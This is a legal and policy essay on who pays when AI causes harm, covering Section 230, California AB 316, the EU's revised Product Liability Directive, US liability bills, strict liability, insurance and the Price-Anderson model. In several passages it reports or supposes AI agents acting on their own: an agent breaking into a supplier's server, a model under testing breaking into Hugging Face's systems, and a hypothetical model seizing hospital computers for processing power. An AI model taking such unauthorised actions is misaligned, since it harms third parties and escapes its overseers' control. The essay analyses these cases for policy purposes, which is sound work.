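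A federal court held in 2024 that a platform keeps its Section 230 protection when it uses AI to moderate other people's posts. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) concludes that whether Section 230 also protects newly generated output is still open.

Developers have some reason to leave open the question of whether Section 230 covers their models' output. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had invented a link between him and an embezzlement scheme. OpenAI won by arguing that nobody could reasonably have understood the output as a statement of fact. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that the company did not invoke Section 230 because it did not want to risk an unfavourable ruling. The decision rests on defamation law, so it offers little guidance on liability for physical injury. In July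 2026, Google failed to end a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false AI statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

Losing Section 230's protection does not make a developer liable. The victim must still prove negligence, a defect or some other legal ground.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm a plaintiff alleges. In the earlier example of an agent that broke into a supplier's server, neither the developer nor the deployer could use this defence.

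Under the statute, a defendant can still present evidence that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was more at fault. This limits the statute's effect, because a developer barred from arguing that the model acted by itself may be able to describe the same event as one it could not have foreseen. A jury can at least test that claim against the developer's own safety reports.

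In August 2026, according to Techdirt, a federal appeals court said that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" of a computer under the federal law against hacking. It is difficult to decide which person that is.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

Europeans have had a right to compensation for defective products since 1985, and the EU updated the rules in 2024 with Directive 2024/2853, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they took all reasonable care. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses and its ability to learn after sale.

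The directive states that software is a product, a question on which American courts are divided, and its preamble treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. But the preamble also says that information is not a product, which could revive the argument over content in *Garcia*. A developer might argue that a model's dangerous answer was only information, and a victim would reply that the software that produced it was defective. The victim's argument seems stronger when a model malfunctions than when it gives a criminal accurate information.

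The rules also make a component's maker liable alongside the product's manufacturer if a defect in the component makes the product defective. The victim can collect the full sum from either. A foundation model built into another company's product fits the definition of a component, which includes intangible items. The rules exempt free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model's weights would normally qualify for this exemption, but a company that publishes them to attract customers to its paid services has a much weaker case.

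A party that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes liable as a manufacturer. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect concerns a part its modification did not affect. This defence is workable for a car with new brakes and a defective original engine, but harder to apply to a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can change parameters throughout the model and nobody can point to the part that gave a bad answer. Running the same request through the original model, as Hacker and Holweg propose, would be better evidence of where the defect came from.

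### Evidence and damage under the directive

The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules make this easier. Once the victim has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect in any of three situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
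- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary or foreseeable use.

The court also presumes the causal link if the defect is established and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. Another rule, particularly suited to AI, covers cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The court then presumes a defect or causal link if the victim shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

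A developer can also avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although a country may restrict this defence. This defence could matter a great deal for models with unexpected abilities. However, the test is what anyone could have discovered, regardless of what the developer knew, and it covers the whole time the developer controls the product. A company that keeps updating its model therefore cannot rely only on what was known at launch.

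Only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property was only for professional use, and loss of data, unless the data was for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses them money. After a cyberattack on a hospital, an injured patient might have a claim, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover the cost of its ruined computers. A voter misled by a chatbot would have no claim under the directive either.

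The directive doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability merely because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. This favours victims more than the American rules on intervening crimes do. But victims must still prove that the product was defective, and helping a criminal doesn't by itself make a model defective.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, though judges must interpret existing law in line with it where they can. The new rules cover only products placed on the market after that date. An older model remains under the 1985 rules unless an update changes the model substantially. Those rules never made clear whether software was a product.

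### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. The proposal dealt with fault-based claims under national law and would not have made anyone liable without fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output.

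The withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive matters most to victims whom the product rules exclude. Hugging Face, the company whose systems an OpenAI model broke into in July 2026, could not claim under the revised Product Liability Directive, both because that directive compensates only individuals and because OpenAI was still testing the model and had not put it on the market. It would have to rely on the fault rules of whichever country's law applied. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how recent incidents with AI agents, including some during testing, have renewed calls for legislation. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is divided.

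### One fault under American and European law

Suppose a developer sells access to a foundation model that sometimes drops the word "not" when it summarises long documents. An appliance company uses the model in a household assistant. The assistant summarises a safety leaflet for a customer and leaves the "not" out of a warning not to mix two cleaning products. The customer mixes them and suffers lung damage from the gas.

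In Europe, the customer can first claim against the appliance company. If its assistant reverses a safety warning in ordinary use, the malfunction is probably obvious enough for a court to presume a defect. To recover damages from the developer as well, the customer must show that the model was defective and that this made the assistant defective. The developer's test results would help, and if the developer refused an order to disclose them, the court would presume that the model was defective. The developer could avoid liability by proving that the appliance company's design caused the defect, for instance because the company's software had cut the leaflet in half before sending it to the model.

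In the United States, the customer could also sue both companies, but the claim against the developer would be less certain. A court would first have to accept that the model was a product and that the claim concerned a design fault, not the words of the summary. Otherwise, the customer would have to prove that the developer had been careless, perhaps because it had found the missing "not" in its own tests and sold the model anyway. American plaintiffs can already demand internal documents and question engineers under oath, so the EU's disclosure rule is a smaller advantage than it first appears.

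| Issue | United States | EU, under the revised directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model a product? | Unsettled, and state laws differ | Yes, as software, though information is not |
| Must the customer prove carelessness? | Yes for negligence; product claims over design often require something similar | No |
| Who must prove the defect? | Usually the customer, though some states shift part of the burden | The customer, with presumptions that the company can rebut |
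| Can the customer reach the developer? | Yes, if the court accepts a component or negligence claim | Yes, if the defective model made the assistant defective |
| What can the customer recover? | Losses from the injury, and sometimes punitive damages | Losses from the injury, with compensation for pain depending on national law |

The outcomes in the table change if the appliance company's only loss is the cost of recalling its assistants. The company has no claim against the developer under the directive, and American tort law rarely compensates purely financial loss, so the result under either system would depend mainly on the company's contract with the developer.

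## Strict liability, negligence or protection from suit: the proposals and the dispute

American politicians disagree about whether gaps like these need a new statute. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that AI would be safest if its creators had to answer for "what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks think existing liability law will work better than new rules. Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that present law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. One reason is that the main federal law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an agent acts by itself.

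Some proposed statutes would make developers liable for harm no matter how careful they had been. Others would make them liable only for carelessness or a defect, and a few would protect developers from suit if they meet certain conditions.

### Paying whatever care the developer took

Weil's case for strict liability starts from the premise that developers understand their own models far better than courts do. In a negligence case, the court has to judge whether a precaution was worth its cost. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm has to make that judgment itself. It also has to consider precautions that no victim's lawyer would think of, and whether to release the model at all.

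This works only if the developer expects to pay, and a catastrophe could cost far more than the developer owns. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil therefore proposes punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, for accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a model takes over a hospital's computers to get more processing power, and staff unplug the servers an hour later. The damage is small, but the same fault might have caused a disaster. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and Weil would drop that requirement for these near misses.

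In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer has $5 billion in assets and could cause a $200 billion disaster. Under strict liability, it chooses a basic safety programme because safer ones cost it more than they save it. A disaster would leave $195 billion of the harm unpaid. If a near miss doing $20 million of damage is ten times as likely as the disaster, a court would have to make up for this by adding a tenth of the unpaid sum, $19.5 billion, to the damages for each near miss, which would take everything the developer has.

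The table shows the cost of each programme plus the developer's expected losses. The last column limits punitive damages to nine times compensation.

| Safety programme | Chance of a near miss | Compensation only | Full near-miss damages | Limited near-miss damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | $104 million | $1.1 billion | $140 million |
| Basic, $10 million | 10% | $62 million | $560 million | $80 million |
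| Advanced, $50 million | 5% | $76 million | $325 million | $85 million |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 1% | $205 million | $255 million | $207 million |

The developer chooses the comprehensive programme, which is also the best one for the public, if it faces full near-miss damages, but goes back to the basic one under the limit. The limit is realistic because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards much above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional, and the full award in this example is 975 times compensation. A legislature could set such awards by statute, but courts might still find them excessive.

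The size of the punitive award also depends on the jury's estimate of the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If that estimate is ten times too high, so is the award. The method does nothing about a disaster that is not preceded by a smaller accident.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a simpler version of strict liability, without near-miss damages. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, wrote it as a model bill for state legislatures. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would be liable without fault if a frontier model caused any of the following:

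- 100 deaths;
- 500 substantial injuries or illnesses;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

The Future of Life Institute argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (July 2026) that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories. The difficulty is real, but the institute overstates it by calling it an "impossible burden", because American courts can order a company to hand over its documents. Even under strict liability, victims would still have to prove causation. The institute is more convincing when it argues that developers who know they will pay for a catastrophe have a reason to make their models safe before release.

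The bill's definition of catastrophe is broader than it looks because it adds up the deaths from all of a developer's models over twelve months. For a company with 500 million users, 100 deaths is one for every five million users, a total that separate cases of bad medical advice could reach without any single disaster. The family of the first person to die would have no claim under the bill until the total was reached.

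Deployers, users and universities would be exempt from the bill, though not from other law. A frontier developer could recover part of the damages only from other frontier developers, and the bill would void any contract in which a customer promised to cover the developer's liability. This would protect start-ups from having to insure a much larger company. But a developer also couldn't make a careless customer share the cost by contract, so it would have to rely on monitoring customers and cutting off risky ones.

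A developer that publishes weights can't do that. For such releases, the bill makes the developer liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes over the next five years, including those caused by models derived from its own. A legislature that used the bill would need to clarify how this rule relates to the general one, which already covers every catastrophe that a frontier model causes, with no five-year limit and no mention of foreseeability. If the open-weight rule replaces the general one, publishing weights would reduce a developer's liability, which is the wrong incentive for the riskier form of release. If it only adds to the general rule, the five-year limit would protect a developer from later claims over derived models but not over the original.

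Courts could also apply strict liability without a new statute. In Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), the business law professor Deven Desai draws on *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an 1868 English case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine. The court held that someone who keeps a thing likely to do "mischief if it escapes" must pay for the damage its escape causes. Desai thinks this rule suits a model that escapes from testing. He also thinks the exception for activities in common use would be less of an obstacle, because most people have no access to such a model.

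Two federal drafts also focus on what models do on their own. Representative Lori Trahan released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm done by their agents. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Trahan seems to have in mind victims like Hugging Face, which had no dealings with the OpenAI model that broke into its systems.

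The SAFE AI Act draft's liability for unintended actions seems to cover an agent that breaks into a supplier's server without being told to, but not a model that gives a poisoner the help they asked for.

### Paying only for carelessness or a defect

The case for requiring fault is that a developer can avoid liability by doing what a careful company would do, so it has no reason to withhold a useful model merely because someone might misuse it. But victims bear the remaining risk. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is adequate for AI agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger to outsiders.

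Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car. If the car injures a child, the parents can sue its maker. The bill treats AI systems as products and lets victims sue developers in federal court on four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, and a defect that makes it unreasonably dangerous. Liability on the last ground is strict, but the victim must still prove the defect.

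The bill would settle several of the questions that make claims against developers uncertain. A model would count as a product, and the victim would not need to have bought it. Victims could recover for purely financial loss, which ordinary negligence law rarely compensates. The harms listed in the bill include "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. That could cover some manipulation by chatbots, although a claim over political persuasion would face First Amendment objections.

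To prove careless design, the victim would have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. The bill sets this requirement only for careless-design claims, and it doesn't define the "defective condition" needed for strict liability. Lawyers would therefore prefer the strict claim, and courts would have to decide how much easier it is to prove.

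This bill poses a greater risk to small developers than the institute's strict liability bill does, because it has no size threshold. It covers almost any software that makes predictions or recommendations, and anyone who designs, codes, owns or substantially modifies it, including for personal use. A deployer also takes on the developer's liability if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. A start-up that built a product on a foreign open-weight model could therefore have to pay for faults in a model it did not help train.

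The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, supports the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. Bexis (2025), a blogger on product liability law, objects that Congress would base a federal framework on alleged chatbot harms for which no court had yet found anyone liable. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* explains that the bill would apply to harm that happened before it passed, which would help earlier victims. It could not have made anyone more careful at the time.

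The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, another model bill for states, explains in more detail what makes a model defective. A court would consider whether people could realistically monitor and stop the model, whether the developer had reasonable safety and security measures, and how well it had tested the model before release. The measures should be reasonably robust against jailbreaks and against fine-tuning that removes safety training. Developers would have to keep records for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them. Without these rules on records, the family of the patient killed in the hospital attack would struggle to prove what the developer had failed to do.

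The bill treats a model's harmful outputs as part of the product, which would avoid the distinction in *Garcia* between an app's design and its content. But that also makes the bill more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

A developer could escape liability by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. This defense would fail if the developer should have known that releasing the model would make the alteration possible. A company that publishes weights could therefore rarely use it when someone removes the safeguards, since people often do this. The defense would mainly cover unusual changes, such as adding a dangerous ability that the original model lacked.

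The institute's two bills also treat small firms differently. The strict liability bill covers a developer only if it has trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and also controls a frontier model. The product liability bill requires only one of these conditions, and its definition of a frontier model has no compute threshold. Any general-purpose model that could cause a death or severe psychological harm without human control might qualify. Read literally, the definition covers many small developers' chatbots, although the word "frontier" was probably not meant to include them.

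Other drafts would impose a duty of care without specifying defects in the same way. Stan reports that the Senate draft of September 2026 would require companies to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The text had not been published, so it was unclear whether victims could sue over a breach or only the government could. If only the government could sue, the duty might make developers more careful without compensating anyone.

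In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn circulated a broader discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act. It would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

### Protection in return for meeting conditions

Supporters of legal protection argue that developers need to know in advance what the law expects of them, and that a promise of protection can persuade them to disclose more. The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, applies this idea to AI tools for professionals such as doctors and lawyers. The bill would protect a developer that published specified information about its model when a professional's use of the tool injured a client. Lummis said that licensed professionals are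 ultimately responsible for their advice. The protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, according to NBC News.

The bill offers a reasonable bargain when a doctor can check a model's answer and carries insurance. It works less well if the model makes a subtle mistake that no doctor could be expected to notice, because the patient might then have no claim against either the doctor or the developer. The bill has little to do with high-consequence misuse, such as a criminal's attack on a hospital, because it deals with professionals advising clients.

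Illinois SB 3444, a 2026 bill, goes much further. It would protect frontier developers from liability even for disasters, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, if they had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

In Ramakrishnan's example, suppose that the required reports cost $1 million and that publishing them gives complete protection. The developer's cheapest choice is then to publish the reports and have no safety programme, even though this leaves the public with an expected loss of $4 billion. If courts treated the absence of any programme as reckless, the developer would choose the basic one, at a total cost of $11 million, and the public's expected loss would still be $2 billion. A condition of this kind can improve safety only if it requires the precautions themselves.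 Some state bills come closer to this by protecting companies that follow risk management practices such as the federal AI Risk Management Framework, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*

Dean Ball's draft statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), would have courts consider how a developer distributed its model and whether anyone had "material control", meaning both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct the system in the situation that led to the harm. The section would create no defence and no presumption for or against liability, and it would leave the burden of proof unchanged, so it is not a liability shield, though it is easy to mistake for one. Ball prefers ordinary tort law to licensing or fixed rules, so the draft belongs with the proposals based on fault.

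The draft could still sway judges in favour of open-weight developers, who lose material control once somebody downloads the weights. Like any test of control after release, it puts too little emphasis on the decision to publish. Ball would also bar states for three years from imposing certain new duties on developers, including disclosure rules, but would leave the states' general liability law alone.

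### What each proposal would change

| Proposal | Does it change behaviour before harm? | Can victims recover? | Can small and open-weight developers survive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weil's proposal | Strongly, if courts allow very large awards | Yes, up to what the developer can pay | Difficult for both if their models are dangerous |
| Institute's strict liability bill | Yes, for catastrophes | Yes, but only after a catastrophe | Most small firms are exempt; large open-weight developers face years of risk |
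| AI LEAD Act | Yes, for harms a victim could prove in court | Yes, including financial loss | Neither has an exemption |
| Institute's product liability bill | Yes, especially testing and record-keeping | Yes, if the model was defective | Difficult for open-weight developers, and many small firms may be covered |
| Senate draft | Yes, if someone enforces the duty | Unclear | Small firms probably fall outside it |
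| RISE Act | It encourages disclosure more than safety | Mainly from the professional | Yes |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Very little | Only for intentional or reckless harm | Yes |
| Ball's draft | About as much as current law | As under current law | Yes, and courts may favour open-weight developers |

The proposals that help victims most are generally the hardest on open-weight developers, partly because a company that gives its weights away has nobody to charge for the damages it expects to pay. A company with ten million paying customers could cover $50 million a year in damages by charging each customer $5 more a year. Strict liability would also discourage some open-weight releases whose benefits exceed their harms, because the publisher doesn't collect most of the benefits, such as the research that other people do with its model. A publisher may therefore be unable to afford the harm a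 model is likely to do even when the model is worth publishing.

For small firms, the more practical problem is the cost of defending a lawsuit, even one they would win. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would spare most of them that cost without exempting a small model designed to find toxic compounds. Of these proposals, the institute's product liability bill comes closest to such a threshold, but it sets the level of danger so low that it would exempt few general-purpose models.

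### Whether this treats the toolmaker as the criminal

Opponents of liability for downstream use argue that it punishes a company for what its customers choose to do. If someone stabs a neighbour, the victim's family can't sue the knife factory. On this view, a developer whose model explains chemistry is no more responsible for a poisoning than a chemistry textbook's writer would be.

The usual reply, that the developer could foresee the misuse, isn't enough by itself, because a knife factory can also foresee that someone will be stabbed. The reply is stronger when the developer has specific evidence of unusual danger, such as tests showing that its model can attack hospital networks. It is stronger still when the developer can reduce the danger at a reasonable cost. A developer that keeps the weights can monitor requests and close accounts, while a knife factory can't watch how its customers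 use their knives.

LawAI gives a practical reason for not holding only the criminal liable, telling senators that existing law will do too little to deter malicious use of AI. If the hacker can't be found and nobody else is legally responsible, a company that could have stopped the attack has less reason to prevent future ones.

These replies justify making developers pay for misuse they could reasonably have prevented, but not for all misuse. The AI LEAD Act comes fairly close to this standard, because its strict liability covers foreseeable misuse but still requires a defect. The institute's strict liability bill goes further, since a developer might have to pay for a catastrophe even if an attacker had defeated every reasonable safeguard. Its supporters can argue that paying compensation is not the same as being found guilty, and that the company profiting from a dangerous activity should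 bear the cost before the victims do. These arguments are more persuasive for an escaped model, where there is no criminal to blame, than for a crime the developer did its best to prevent.

The objection is strongest when the penalties are criminal. In October 2026 Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Stanciuc reports that a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking skills. That requirement of fault is essential if a developer can be convicted, because a criminal penalty does treat the toolmaker as a criminal. Hawley's call for new AI regulation also put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to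 Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

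## Whether licensing and liability replace or reinforce each other

A developer could need a licence to release a model and still have to pay damages if the model hurts someone. The best-known account of when a government should use both tools is Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argues that the choice between regulating before harm and awarding damages afterwards depends on four things:

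- whether the company or the government knows more about the risk;
- whether the company could pay for all the harm it might cause;
- whether its victims are likely to sue;
- how much each system costs to run.

Damages work well for everyday accidents. In an example from Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), a homeowner cuts down a tree and it hits the neighbour's garage. No official could know as much about that tree as its owner, the owner can probably afford to pay for the garage, and the neighbour knows whom to sue. None of this is true of a factory that slowly gives thousands of people cancer, so governments regulate such risks in advance.

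### The four factors applied to AI models

A developer usually knows more than a regulator about its own model and can match its precautions to that model's risks, which favours liability. But governments know some things that developers don't, such as which groups are trying to build chemical weapons. In his basic model, Shavell also assumes that each company knows how much harm it could do. This assumption fails if, as Ramakrishnan expects, developers avoid testing for fear of lawsuits.

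Developers' limited ability to pay is a reason to use liability for ordinary accidents and regulation for catastrophes. A large developer can easily pay $10 million to the family of someone its model helped to poison, but it could not pay for the damage from an attack that shut down a country's hospitals.

The chance of a lawsuit depends on the danger and on how the developer released the model. When an attacker uses downloaded weights, the victims have no logs to show which model was involved. Mass manipulation is even less likely to lead to a lawsuit, because it affects many people slightly and few of them have a legal claim. Shavell treats dispersed or hard-to-trace harm as a reason to regulate. In the United States, though, the First Amendment would probably prevent the government from refusing a licence because a model is too persuasive, so licensing and liability are both weak tools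 against mass manipulation.

Liability costs less to run than licensing, since courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to examine harmless models too. The saving is small for frontier models. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories, and a government can afford to inspect that many. It could not inspect everyone who fine-tunes a model, so liability suits most of them better.

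Shavell also shows how the tools can reinforce each other. In a numerical example, an accident could cost from $10,000 to $100,000, depending on the company. The regulator can't tell the companies apart, so it has to require the same spending on safety from all of them. Without liability, the best requirement is $86.12. If each company has $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued after an accident, the best requirement falls to $70, because the prospect of damages makes most companies spend more than that anyway. If each has only $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued, the best requirement is again $86.12, and liability doesn't make any company more careful.

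The example suggests that a licensing authority could set lighter conditions for harms that developers can pay for and victims can trace, but would have to set conditions for catastrophes as if liability did not exist.

### When the harm is larger than the developer

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court would award. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) points out that such a company treats a loss greater than its assets as if it were equal to them. Suppose a developer with $20 billion faces a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of harm, and a $500 million precaution would halve that chance. The expected savings are:

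- for society, 0.5% × $200 billion = $1 billion;
- for the developer, 0.5% × $20 billion = $100 million.

The precaution is worth twice as much to society as it costs, but a developer that cares only about money declines to buy it, because the precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had more than $100 billion in assets.

Like Ramakrishnan, Shavell finds that this problem is less severe under negligence. If courts required the precaution, a developer that bought it would not be liable, and so would avoid the whole 1% chance of losing $20 billion, an expected loss of $200 million. That is still less than the precaution costs, but a developer with more than $50 billion to lose would buy it.

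The table shows how other rules change the developer's choice. It assumes that strict liability applies in every row except the second and that insurance premiums equal the expected harm.

| Rule | What the developer saves by taking the precaution | Does it pay $500 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $100 million | No |
| Negligence, if courts require the precaution | $200 million | No |
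| Compulsory reserves of $50 billion | $250 million | No |
| Compulsory reserves of $120 billion | $600 million | Yes |
| Compulsory $200 billion insurance, if the insurer can check the precaution | $1 billion | Yes |
| The same insurance, if the insurer cannot check | Nothing | No |
| Licence that requires the precaution | The right to release the model | Yes, if release is worth the cost |

The developer would not buy full insurance voluntarily, because $1.8 billion of the $2 billion premium would cover losses beyond its assets, which it would never have to bear. A law could require it to buy the policy, and the premium would then fall by $1 billion if it took the precaution.

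But compulsory insurance can also make a company less careful. Suppose a precaution with the same effect cost only $50 million. An uninsured developer would buy it to save $100 million. A fully insured developer would not, unless the insurer could see the precaution and reduce the premium. Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005) reaches the same conclusion for liability insurance in general, so compulsory insurance for AI would depend on insurers being able to inspect developers. Insurers can more easily check whether a company has installed a filter than whether its staff take warnings seriously.

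Higher reserves avoid this difficulty because the developer's own money is at stake. However, they exclude every company that could pay for the average harm but not the worst case. A rule requiring $120 billion would leave only a few of the world's largest companies in the industry. Shavell also discusses making a parent company pay when its subsidiary can't. This would stop a rich company from putting its riskiest model in a subsidiary with few assets, but it would not help with an independent developer.

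A licence condition works even if the developer has no assets, but the regulator has to know which precaution to require, and the condition does not make the developer consider the harm that remains. Suppose the model would earn $700 million. With a licence condition, releasing it costs the developer $500 million for the precaution and $100 million in expected damages, so the developer releases it. The full cost to society is $1.5 billion. Full insurance would make the developer bear that cost and withhold the model. That would be the right result unless the model benefited other people by more than $800 million, which is possible for a model that speeds up medical research.

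### What nuclear power shows

American nuclear law combines licensing, compulsory insurance, a shared fund and a limit on liability. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 introduced the insurance requirement and the limit, and Congress added the shared fund in 1975. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the limit helped encourage private investment in nuclear plants.

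Each nuclear plant's owner has to buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the covered reactors contribute up to $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge. With 95 reactors in 2025, the insurance, contributions and surcharge totaled about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The industry owes nothing above that sum. Congress would have to approve any further compensation, and the 2018 edition of *Price-Anderson Act* notes that the law does not specify where the money would come from.

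The scheme gives victims a source of money that doesn't depend on one utility's wealth, but it does much less to make that utility careful. If a reactor's owner faced the same choice as the AI developer, the $500 million precaution would reduce its insurance premium by at most $2.5 million and its expected contribution to the fund by about $0.8 million. The owners of the other 94 reactors would together save about $78 million, which gives them some reason to watch one another. But the owner's main reasons to take the precaution would be the licence and the fear of losing its own plant. Beyond Nuclear, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, objects that the Act shields the industry from full liability, which is true for a disaster much larger than the limit.

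By 2018, no accident had drawn on the Price-Anderson Act's shared fund, because none had caused more public damage than the first layer of insurance could cover, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Congress still extended the Act in 2024 until the end of 2065, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024).

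A similar fund for AI would have far fewer contributors. Five developers paying $158 million each would raise $790 million. Matching the $15 billion that reactor owners would contribute before the surcharge would take $3 billion from each developer, which is realistic for the largest companies. Covering a $200 billion disaster after $500 million of insurance would take $39.9 billion from each, twice what the developer in the example owns. The same flaw might also affect several developers' models at once, so those developers could be facing claims of their own when they had to pay into the fund.

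The licence and the compulsory contributions are the useful parts of the nuclear system, but copying its limit on liability would be a mistake. Leading AI companies and their partners are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on new systems, as Ramakrishnan notes, so they don't need a limit to attract investment. A limit of $16.3 billion would also reduce the developer's expected saving from the precaution, from $100 million to about $82 million.

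### Whether insurers can price an AI catastrophe

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommended compulsory liability insurance to a Senate committee in March 2026. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), he proposed basing coverage on a system's capabilities and risks, and expected premiums to become more accurate with experience.

Insurers, by contrast, have been moving to limit their coverage of generative AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording much of the industry uses, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability insurance, the policy that most businesses buy to cover injuries to other people. One clause excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Verisk's broad definition of generative AI, as quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions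 for Generative AI Exposures*, covers any trained model that can create "content or responses", including text and code. In July 2026 a lawyer who works on insurance disputes told Insurance Journal (2026) that insurers were "moving very quickly to limit this exposure", and that more of them were asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses.

These exclusions affect deployers as well as developers. If a start-up sells a symptom checker that injures a patient, its ordinary insurance might no longer cover the claim. If the start-up cannot pay either, the patient has more reason to seek compensation from the developer.

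AI risks may still be insurable despite the exclusions. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) argues that other policies may still cover some losses, such as cyber insurance for a business interruption. A lawyer quoted in Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* thinks the new wording will help insurers define and price AI risks. An insurer may exclude a risk from a general policy to sell separate cover for it. The law firm Fenwick reports that some insurers are adding explicit AI cover, though exclusions are more common. In 2025, for example, the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that pays if an AI tool performs worse than it did in their initial assessment.

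Policies like Armilla's are possible because testers can measure how often a chatbot is right, but nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe in the same way. If an insurer could only estimate that chance as between 0.1% and 5%, a fair premium for $200 billion of cover could be anywhere from $200 million to $10 billion. The insurer would have just as much trouble deciding how large a discount to give for a precaution. And if thousands of its customers used the same model, one fault could lead to claims from all of them at once.

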